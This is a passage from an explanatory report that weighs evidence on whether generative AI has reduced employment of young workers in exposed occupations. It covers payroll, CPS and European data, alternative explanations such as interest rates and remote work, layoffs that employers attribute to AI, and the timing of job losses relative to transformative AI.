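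The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole than in the ADP payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results for 2022 to 2024 against the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. In the payroll records, young workers' employment grew about 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, it grew only about two points less, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. The sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore more reliable for private office industries than for the whole economy.

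### Office and customer service work

Dominski and colleagues used the nationally representative Current Population Survey (CPS) to measure how employment in each occupation changed between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. They then tested whether employment changed more in occupations whose exposure to AI had risen more. To compare similar occupations, they adjusted for workers' age, sex, race, education and region.

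They report results per standard deviation of the rise in exposure, which is about 12 points on their 100-point scale, or roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. The estimates below are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

| Workers | Change in number per standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | −1.9 | −4.7 to +1.0 |
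| Under 30 | −8.2 | −12.0 to −4.4 |
| 30 to 49 | +0.7 | −2.5 to +3.8 |
| 50 to 64 | −0.8 | −4.5 to +2.9 |
| Under 30, no degree | −9.8 | −14.9 to −4.7 |
| Under 30, graduates | −2.9 | −9.7 to +3.9 |
| 30 to 49, graduates | +4.5 | +0.3 to +8.7 |

Total employment did not clearly fall in occupations whose exposure rose more. People under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs, so an 8% fall in their employment reduces the total by about 2%, which is almost all of the estimate for workers of all ages. The same comparison for the years before generative AI shows no such fall among young workers.

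The fall was largest among young people without a degree. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 37% of workers have no bachelor's degree, although AI exposure is often discussed as a problem for graduates. The estimate for young graduates is uncertain, and its range includes both no fall and a fall almost as large as the estimate for non-graduates.

As in the payroll records, young people seem to be struggling to enter these occupations, while existing workers do not seem to be losing their jobs at a higher rate. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had last worked in exposed occupations. Dominski and colleagues also linked monthly interviews with the same people to count how many joined and left each occupation. Among young workers without a degree, each standard deviation of exposure went with about 1.5 fewer people joining per month for every 100 workers, and no increase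 in the number leaving. Most of the missing recruits would have been people who were not employed. The researchers consider these linked data informative but less precise than their main estimates.

The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations rose, and more of them worked full time. But unemployment among graduates of all ages who had last worked in these occupations also rose, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of exposure.

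These changes made the workforce in exposed occupations older and better educated. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share of full-time workers who were under 30 fell by 1.6 percentage points and the share with a degree rose by 1.8. The number of part-time workers fell by about 7%. Average hourly pay rose by about 2% because exposed occupations employed fewer young, lower-paid workers. A worker with the same characteristics earned no more than before.

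Dominski and colleagues split the estimated fall in employment among people under 30 into contributions from each occupation. An occupation adds to the estimate if its exposure rose more than expected given its workforce and its young employment did worse than expected. Because the estimate compares occupations with each other, one whose exposure rose less than expected and whose young employment did better adds just as much.

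| Occupational group | Share of the under-30 estimate |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 42% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12% |
| Arts and media | 11% |
| Transportation | 9% |
| Business, financial, architecture and engineering | 7% |
| Computer and mathematical | 2% |

Office and administrative support accounts for 42% of the estimate but only 13% of young workers. Healthcare practitioners also contribute, because their exposure to AI rose little while employment of young workers in those jobs held up. Occupations whose exposure rose less than average account for about two fifths of the estimate, so part of the 8% reflects healthy demand for nurses, drivers and other workers AI can't easily replace.

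Customer service representatives make up 35% of the young workers lost from the most exposed quarter of occupations. Secretaries and administrative assistants, human resources workers, management analysts and bookkeeping clerks follow, with 5 to 8% each. Exposure rose most in computer and mathematical occupations, by 53 points on average, but these occupations contribute almost nothing. Sales, management and legal occupations reduce the estimate because their exposure rose more than average while their employment of young workers held up.

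Much of the fall is recent. Comparisons that end in 2025 show a fall of 3 to 5% among workers under 30 per standard deviation. The estimate was 3.2 log points for the three years to the last quarter of 2025, and 8.2 for the three years to the first quarter of 2026. The jump could be partly noise, because each estimate has a margin of error of about five points and the CPS collected no data in October 2025. AI agents were also spreading through workplaces at the time and may have caused the acceleration, but two quarters of data are too few to tell.

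### Where the two studies agree and differ

The two studies broadly agree that total employment in exposed occupations has not clearly fallen and that experienced workers have largely kept their jobs. They also agree that young people are scarcer in these occupations mainly because fewer are entering them.

The 19% and 8% figures can't be compared directly, because the 19% is the gap between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, while the 8% is for one standard deviation of exposure. Those quarters differ by about 2.6 standard deviations, so the CPS estimate implies a gap of about 21 log points (8.2 × 2.6), or 19%, which matches the payroll figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because the CPS estimate adjusts for differences in the workforce and the payroll figure does not. Without that adjustment, the number of young workers in the CPS fell by about 9% in the most exposed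 quarter and rose by about 3% in the least exposed, a gap of about 12%.

One would expect a smaller gap in the CPS because Dominski and colleagues count everyone under 30. In the payroll records, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 to 19 percentage points for 22-to-25-year-olds and 5 to 7 points for 26-to-30-year-olds, depending on which firms the researchers included.

Only Dominski and colleagues emphasise workers without degrees, but the payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues show a similar pattern. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the difference was visible among workers up to age 30. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, employment of young workers fell overall, with much less difference between more and less exposed jobs. In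 both studies, exposure best separates growing from shrinking occupations among jobs that do not usually require a degree.

The ADP and CPS data differ most clearly on software developers. The number of young developers in the ADP panel has fallen substantially, but in the CPS computing occupations contribute only 2% of the fall among under-30s. Part of the difference comes from method. Dominski and colleagues compare developers with people in occupations with similar workforces, many of them graduate jobs where young people have also done badly. Their comparison starts in early 2023, so it leaves out any jobs that technology firms cut in the last weeks of 2022. The CPS also includes developers at new companies, which the ADP panel leaves out. Dominski and colleagues cite an earlier CPS analysis by Chandar, in which total employment of software developers grew through early 2025.

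Neither study's main finding depends on software developers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computing occupations, the gap among 22-to-25-year-olds barely changed. More of the evidence comes from customer service and clerical workers than from developers, though public attention has focused on developers.

### Jobs that employers never created

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has about 1.5 million, or 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had followed its 2005–19 path. The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million or so that path would have produced. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded.

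White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for less than half of the 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing relative to trend. The rest is predicted growth that did not happen.

The estimate depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment was going to grow more slowly after 2019 for other reasons, fewer jobs are missing. The institute's researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. The estimate covers white-collar work as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the missing workers are clerks, analysts or programmers.

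A fall of 700,000 white-collar jobs is hard to reconcile with the ADP panel, where employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The two sources group jobs differently. The panel leaves out firms that opened or closed, and its total employment grew about twice as fast as national payrolls, so the national count is better evidence for this question.

Job advertisements also suggest weaker demand, but they are volatile. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while it was almost unchanged across the economy. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, put the gap in adverts between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July 2026 and 29% in September. A gap that shrinks this quickly is an unreliable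 guide to permanent change. Revelio Labs also finds that most of the change in what workers do happens within jobs, so it would not appear in counts of workers by occupation.

Massenkoff and McCrory measure exposure with a score that counts the tasks people use Claude for. They found no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, according to Digital Applied (2026). This is consistent with the other evidence because unemployment by occupation leaves out young people who never got a first job in the field. Their test could also detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. Dominski and colleagues' estimate for all workers implies a difference of about 0.4 points between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, which is too small for that test to detect.

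Both kinds of measure work worst for recent graduates. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), groups people by what they studied instead of the job they hold, so it includes those who never found work in their field. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

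This can be reconciled with the CPS finding that young people without degrees lost most, because the CPS estimate for young graduates is uncertain enough to allow a substantial fall. The CPS also counts a graduate who takes a shop job as a retail worker, so part of the effect on graduates appears in their pay and industry. However, Dominski and colleagues cite a study by Fairlie and Wu that found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates up to the summer of 2026. Graduates may be finding work that pays less than the jobs they trained for.

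### Evidence from outside the United States

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Nordic government registers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark as in the ADP records. But changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. Their study covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 firms, and Digital Applied reports that it found no significant effect on pay or hours in 2023 and 2024.

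The Danish result shows that the number of young workers in exposed occupations can fall without any visible link to their employers' use of AI. AI could still be a cause, because employer encouragement is a crude measure of use, and firms may hire less in anticipation of what AI will do. Dominski and colleagues cite Finnish and Norwegian studies that found little effect on young workers, but also research by Klein Teeselink, based on British data, that found sizeable falls in the number of young workers in exposed jobs.

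In contrast to the American results, employment across Europe grew faster in occupations more exposed to AI, both before and after generative AI arrived. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* by combining employment data for up to 27 countries with exposure scores for nine broad groups of occupations. After generative AI arrived, growth picked up most in the least exposed third of groups, which narrowed the gap, but the more exposed groups still grew fastest.

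The European result is evidence against large losses of exposed jobs overall, but only weak evidence about narrower groups of workers. Its nine occupational groups are too broad to separate customer service staff from other clerks, and the data combine workers of all ages. The most exposed groups also include professionals, whose numbers have grown for decades, and that growth could easily hide a fall among their youngest recruits.

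Bertamini and colleagues also tested whether employment grows more slowly in countries where AI hiring is growing quickly. They used a widely quoted index that compares growth in hiring of people with AI skills to growth in all hiring. When the index was one standard deviation higher, total employment growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower. A fall in ordinary hiring would produce this pattern even if AI displaced no one, because it both raises the index and slows employment growth.

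The result also depended mostly on two or three countries, and in the data that run to 2025 it disappeared when the researchers left out 2021, when the European labour survey changed. They calculated that their data could reliably detect only effects at least 1.8 times as large as their estimate. European evidence of this kind can therefore neither establish displacement nor rule out a modest amount of it.

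### Which losses repeat the routine pattern?

The routine-task hypothesis would have predicted most of these losses. In 2003 Autor and colleagues listed record-keeping and repetitive customer service among the tasks that computers could take over. Customer service representatives, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks account for about half of the decline in young workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations in the CPS. The number of young workers held steady or grew mostly in health care, protective services, transportation and food service, where much of the work is physical or face-to-face and was also hard for earlier computers to do.

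The age pattern of job losses is weak evidence of anything new, since employers also stopped recruiting young people into occupations that shrank in earlier decades. The gains among graduates aged 30 to 49 also resemble the effects of earlier computers, which helped experienced people who analyse information and manage others but reduced the number of people who only processed it.

The number of customer service representatives grew by 32% between 2008 and 2018, although commentators had expected machines to take the work. Websites and phone menus could handle the simplest requests, but a person still had to work out what a confused or angry customer wanted. If AI is responsible for the recent fall, it is doing a part of the job that earlier software could not, so the fall is not just a repeat of earlier automation, even though customer service has long been classed as routine work.

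Human resources workers and management analysts fit the old pattern less well. They advise, persuade and investigate, which are non-routine tasks that earlier computers made more valuable. They account for between a tenth and a sixth of the young workers lost from the most exposed quarter of occupations. Job titles are a poor guide to tasks here, since a junior human resources worker may spend most of the day processing forms, and the CPS does not record which tasks people do.

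Job losses among software developers would be the clearest break with the past, because programming requires solving unfamiliar problems and demand for it grew for decades as computers spread. The evidence for such losses comes mainly from young developers in the ADP panel, and the CPS does not confirm it. The difficulties of new graduates with degrees exposed to AI may be another break, but they could also be a continuation of the weak demand for graduates since about 2000.

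By mid-2026, the number of young people in legal occupations in the CPS had not fallen relative to what the size of the young workforce would predict. Legal work is a useful comparison because language models handle drafting and research well, and earlier software could not do these tasks. If AI were already replacing beginners wherever it could do their work, the number of young lawyers and paralegals should have fallen too.

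## Could causes other than AI explain those losses?

Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are office jobs that people can do from home, that employ a lot of graduates, and that grew quickly during the pandemic. Anything else that reduced hiring for such jobs after 2021 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

Researchers usually test a rival explanation by adding a control. To control for remote work, for example, they compare occupations that are equally easy to do from home but differ in their exposure to AI. If the gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations disappears, remote work may be the cause. The table shows how controls change the estimates in the two main American studies. The payroll figures compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The Current Population Survey (CPS) figures are for each standard deviation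 of the rise in exposure.

| Control | Payroll records, ages 22 to 25 | CPS, under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | −17.9 points | −8.2% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | – |
| Computing occupations left out | Almost unchanged | −8.5% |
| Mix of industries | – | −6.6% |
| Remote work | −15.2 to −17.3 points | −4.4% to −7.6% |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | Already in the starting estimate |
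| Interest rates, remote work and graduates together | −8.0 points | – |

### The rise in interest rates

In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, so many hire fewer people. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate rises explain the fall in young people's employment better than AI does. Both work at Google, which sells AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, published their paper.

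Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed more than 238 million American job adverts. Adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in these occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries the most sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty.

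They also doubt that firms could have adopted AI quickly enough. Nearly half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT into their software that March and did not launch a business version with data protection until August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

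The age pattern may also arise partly because a general hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest group most. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where firms hire nobody for a year and lay nobody off. A year later the group aged 22 to 25 is a quarter smaller, because one year's worth of workers has turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have joined. Older groups stay the same size, because younger colleagues age into them. By the same reasoning, if everyone joins at 22 and employers permanently cut hiring by a fifth, the youngest group will be a fifth smaller after four years, even if AI has had no particular effect on beginners' work. Adverts for junior and senior roles in the occupations most exposed to AI did fall roughly in parallel from spring 2022.

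Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In both cases, the most and least exposed occupations are more alike in how much they depend on new recruits, so ageing is less likely to explain the gap between occupations. The finding does not show that AI is replacing beginners in particular, because a general cut in hiring for exposed jobs would also affect the youngest group most.

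Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found a similarly early decline using records of unemployment benefit claims. Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely than others to claim, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had vanished in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT's launch appeared to have a large effect, but the period after it made no significant difference once the researchers allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

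This is good evidence against dating AI's effects from November 2022, but weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. The model uses a single national interest rate, which rose in 2022 and stayed high, so anything else that began around then and lasted would fit almost as well. Benefit claims also record people who lost a job, while most of the decline among young workers comes from employers hiring fewer of them.

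Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study people looking for a first job. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to enter the most exposed jobs, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They were also less likely to enter well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the job market for graduates was weaker overall. The profiles only cover jobs that started by December 2024, so they can't be used to determine what caused the larger gaps of 2025 and 2026.

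Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using earlier research by the economist Gregor Zens and his co-authors, who estimated how employment in each occupation responds when rates change. AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive than average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the payroll gap almost unchanged, as the table shows.

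Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research for the opposite view, because it found that rate rises hit workers in easily automated jobs hardest. Both can be right, since the jobs older machines could automate are not the same as those exposed to AI. But the estimates come from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries, so the estimates may understate what the 2022 rises did to office work. A stronger argument against interest rates as the cause is that the payroll gap kept growing after rates peaked and began to fall.

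In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs before 2024. When they controlled for everything that affected a whole firm in a given month, the decline became significant only in 2024.

Job adverts suggest a similar date for AI's influence. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate the exposure to AI of tasks in 9.4 million American adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, which fits the interest-rate explanation. But after the third quarter of 2023, employers moved hiring away from the kinds of job that had been most exposed. They also listed fewer tasks that AI can do in adverts for the jobs they still offered, which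 accounted for about 40% of the fall in average exposure. Higher interest rates could reduce the number of adverts, but there is no obvious reason they would change the tasks in them.

Rising interest rates and AI may also have combined to cause the losses. American firms made most of their past cuts to routine jobs during recessions, so the rate rises could have prompted some firms to stop hiring for work that they then found AI could do.

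### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back from 2022. Job adverts for software developers peaked early that year and then fell sharply. Frank and colleagues suggest that employers may simply have been correcting for overhiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the boom with payroll records that go back to 2018. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by about November 2022, reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. Firms that overhired might cut below their old level for a while, but this decline has lasted more than three years.

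The researchers acknowledge that their results can't establish cause and effect, because exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT. But the boom in technology hiring explains little of the gap, which is only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded.

Dominski and colleagues tested a broader version of this explanation, that office work as a whole did worse after 2022. They compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as one clerical job with another. The fall in young workers was then 9.7% per standard deviation, slightly larger than the original 8.2%.

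They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis on data from 2017 to 2022, when generative AI could not have had an effect. They found no sign that the occupations whose exposure later rose most were already losing young workers. The estimated fall was 0.7%, with a margin of error of about four points either way. This makes a long-standing decline unlikely. It does not rule out causes that began in 2022, because the employment comparison ends that September, when interest rates had been rising for only six months.

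### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work could reduce the hiring of beginners because they are harder to train and supervise from a distance. Remote work also affects many of the same occupations as AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) report a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings for remote work and for AI exposure. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, while electricians and caretakers are near the bottom.

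Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In separate models, an increase of two standard deviations in either remote work or AI exposure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When they included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

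One study also tested whether firms' actual use of remote work mattered. It matched firms whose mix of occupations made them as likely as each other to adopt remote work and to adopt AI, then compared those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that did not. Juniors made up a smaller share of hires between 2023 and 2025 at the firms that had offered remote work.

In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Emanuel et al. (2026) estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2017–19. Unemployment rose by almost one percentage point among young graduates in jobs that people can do remotely. In other jobs, the unemployment gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed.

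Emanuel and her co-authors also studied a large company where employees, especially young ones, received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it went back to hiring them for teams that worked together in person, but not for teams spread across locations. A rise in interest rates would not explain that difference. The 64% figure is less certain because it is a rough calculation that attributes the whole difference between the two kinds of job to remote work.

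Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat Lambert and Schindler's analysis with payroll data, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suggest that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and adverts, and a data company's classification of which roles are junior, while the payroll study uses workers' ages. The payroll study also found a gap among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, filing clerk and receptionist.

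Dominski and colleagues used the CPS's questions about working from home to control for remote work. Controlling for the change in remote work since 2023 reduced the estimated fall in young workers only from 8.2% to 7.6%. Adding a control for the initial level of remote work reduced it to between 4.4% and 4.7%. At least half of the estimate remains under every control they tried, although the 4.4% figure is not statistically significant.

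The three studies disagree partly because AI exposure and remote work are closely related, which makes their effects hard to separate. If one is measured less accurately, a model that includes both tends to attribute some of its effect to the other. Lambert and Schindler concluded from simulations that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate for this to explain their result. However, holding remote work fixed mostly means comparing one desk job with another, where AI exposure scores are least reliable.

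Remote work may also have made it easier to use AI. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic put rote office tasks into a form machines could read. A task that a manager has to write down for a colleague at home is also easier to give to a language model. If so, remote work and AI are not really competing explanations, and controlling for remote work removes part of AI's effect.

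Offshoring could explain some of the losses, because firms can often send abroad the work that people can do from home. Customer service, which accounts for the largest share of the fall in the CPS, is an obvious example of such work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that offshoring can't be the whole explanation, because AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely declined as well. This test is indirect, since their payroll records and the CPS cover only workers in the United States and can't show whether a firm that stopped hiring customer service staff in Ohio started hiring them in Manila.

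### The tax treatment of software research

Until 2022, American firms could deduct the full cost of research from their taxable profits immediately. A change to Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction over five years, and the rule covered software developers' salaries. A company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would previously have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it would owe tax on at least $800,000 that it had already spent.

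This made developers more expensive to employ just as their job adverts began to fall. Frank and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, since they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. It could explain part of the loss of young developers in the payroll data, but it poorly explains the fall in clerical and customer service workers.

### The education of the workforce

School and university closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work. Demand for graduates might also have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, and some economists think it has been weakening since about 2000. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates, so either change would affect those occupations more strongly.

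Controlling for education weakens the payroll result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 to 9.1 points and is only marginally significant. When they use firms that have been in the records since 2021 instead of 2018, the gap falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is no longer significant. Very few occupations allow a fair comparison, because none in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

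If graduates' jobs declined because schooling got worse, the lower figure, which controls for education, is the better estimate of AI's effect. If they declined because AI is good at the written knowledge that universities teach, then education is part of how AI affects employment, and controlling for it hides some of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

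The CPS results fit the schooling explanation less well. Dominski and colleagues' starting estimate already adjusts for the education of each occupation's workers, and the fall was largest among young people without a degree. Frank and colleagues also found that, after ChatGPT's launch, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills got their first job slightly faster than other graduates. This does not fit easily with the idea that AI has made those skills worthless, although stronger students may have chosen those courses.

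### Slower growth of the labour force

Employment can stall or fall because fewer people are looking for work, and unemployment can then fall too. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). A single month's figures are often misleading, though.

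A general shortage of workers would not explain why exposed occupations did worse than others. The average American occupation lost about 3% of its workers under 30 between early 2023 and early 2026, but the estimates compare occupations with each other, so a shared loss cancels out. It is more plausible that fewer young people want exposed jobs, perhaps because they expect AI to take them. This would fit the CPS finding that fewer people entered these occupations while unemployment among young people who had worked in them did not rise. But if employers were short of applicants, they would probably advertise more and offer higher starting pay. Adverts for exposed jobs fell instead, and the payroll records show no clear link between exposure and starting pay.

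The payroll results are also harder to check against the American Community Survey because the Census Bureau recently improved its immigration estimates. This changed how it scales up the 2024 survey to represent the whole country, so comparing the number of workers in 2022 and 2024 is risky. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted survey respondents without scaling, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers rose from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below the gap in their payroll data. They concede that the size of the gap appears to be specific to their sample, and that some of the missing workers may have moved to firms outside it.

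### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers' own explanations might seem to be the most direct evidence of why jobs were lost. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026, the most for that month since 2022. The total for the first eleven months was 692,510, 41% lower than a year earlier.

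Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of November's cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's figures. That was 28% of the total and more than sixteen times October's number. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same period of 2025 and 21% of all cuts. Challenger has counted 214,218 such cuts since it began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023.

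A figure that can rise sixteenfold in a month mostly reflects announcements by a few large companies. It also counts plans, some of which will take years to carry out. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Cuts like these may come more from conventional factory and warehouse automation than from language models. In *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, notes that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, are now citing AI.

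Critics call it "AI washing" when companies exaggerate AI's role in job cuts to hide over-hiring or weak results. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the job-data company Lightcast want employers to name the work that AI is changing. This would make their claims easier to check.

Companies may also under-report AI's role, since telling staff that software has replaced their colleagues could damage morale and attract bad publicity. More importantly, layoff figures omit the jobs that firms don't fill. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

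Challenger sorts cuts by industry and state, so its figures can't show whether a technology company laid off programmers, recruiters or receptionists. Its count of cuts that employers attribute to AI is therefore more useful for tracking how executives talk about AI than for measuring AI's effect on particular occupations.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

A better test would compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. Interest rates, tax rules and the supply of graduates affect both groups, so a difference in job losses that appears after one group adopts AI is more likely to be due to AI.

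Studies of firms that adopted AI have so far produced conflicting results. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger identified adopters by their adverts for staff to integrate generative AI, and found that these firms' junior employment fell relative to other firms' from 2023, mainly because they hired fewer people. But SIEPR cites a study of customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, which found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI. The growth came mainly from the firms that spent most on AI per employee. SIEPR also cites Federal Reserve research that found no sign that adoption reduced job adverts. In the Census Bureau's business survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and gains were as common as losses.

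ADP removes firm names from its records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't link the records to data on AI adoption. They compared states instead. Among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. This would be expected if AI were the cause, but the states that use Claude most probably also have more technology companies and remote work.

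Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four problems with comparisons between firms. The most obvious is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A growing company can spend more on new software, so Ramp's adopters might have grown by 10% anyway. A struggling company might buy AI because it has already decided to cut staff, which would bias the result in the other direction.

It is also hard to tell which firms have adopted AI. A firm may pay for AI that its staff ignore, while employees at a supposed non-adopter use their own ChatGPT accounts. If so, adopters and non-adopters are more alike than they appear, and comparing them understates any effect of AI on jobs.

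Firms may also change their hiring before they use AI. If a company without AI stops recruiting analysts because it expects to need fewer next year, AI has reduced its hiring, but the comparison counts it as unaffected. Frank and colleagues describe some evidence against this happening. In an experiment, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to think that it could automate more white-collar work, but did not change their hiring plans.

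Comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't can also mislead, because adopters affect their competitors. Suppose two companies each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, lowers its prices, wins customers from the other and grows to 105 employees, while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter now has 20 more employees than its rival, but total employment has fallen from 200 to 190. A company could avoid self-selection by giving AI to randomly chosen teams and comparing their later hiring with that of other teams, but the experiment would miss the jobs lost at competitors.

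## Would the job losses come before transformative AI or after it?

Job losses come after the AI ability that causes them, because AI can take over a job only once it can do the work. They could still come before transformative AI if AI learns to do some jobs long before it can do most of them. How much warning they give depends on how long that gap lasts and how long employers take to react.

Suppose AI becomes good enough for customer service in 2025 and employers take five years to cut the jobs, so the losses appear in 2030. The losses would give five years' warning if transformative AI arrives in 2035, but would come two years after it if it arrives in 2028. People who expect the losses to come after transformative AI think that employers are slow to cut jobs or that AI is improving very fast, and people who expect the losses to come first think the opposite.

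### Why job losses may come late

Employers can take years to shed workers they no longer need. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects predictions about American jobs on the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives an example from Patrick Molgaard, one of the platform's professional forecasters. The number of photographic process workers, who develop and print film, fell by half between 2010 and 2015, or about 13% a year, although digital cameras had already made most of their work unnecessary. Telephone operators took decades to disappear. Molgaard expects new companies built around AI to replace established ones in many industries over several years.

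AI may spread faster than these examples suggest, because an office can start using it without buying new machinery. Another forecaster on the hub argues that companies using AI heavily could force competitors to adapt sooner. But only 15% of American workers used AI every day in May 2026, so most workplaces are still at an early stage.

Companies also tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which delays the fall in employment. A company that needs a fifth fewer staff and loses a tenth of its workforce each year takes about two years to shrink without layoffs. It takes longer when fewer people quit, as is happening now in the United States. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) cites an estimate that about 349,000 fewer people resign each month than would be expected from their dissatisfaction with their careers. The first sign of AI's effect should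 therefore be a fall in hiring, and the current losses among young workers are in hiring.

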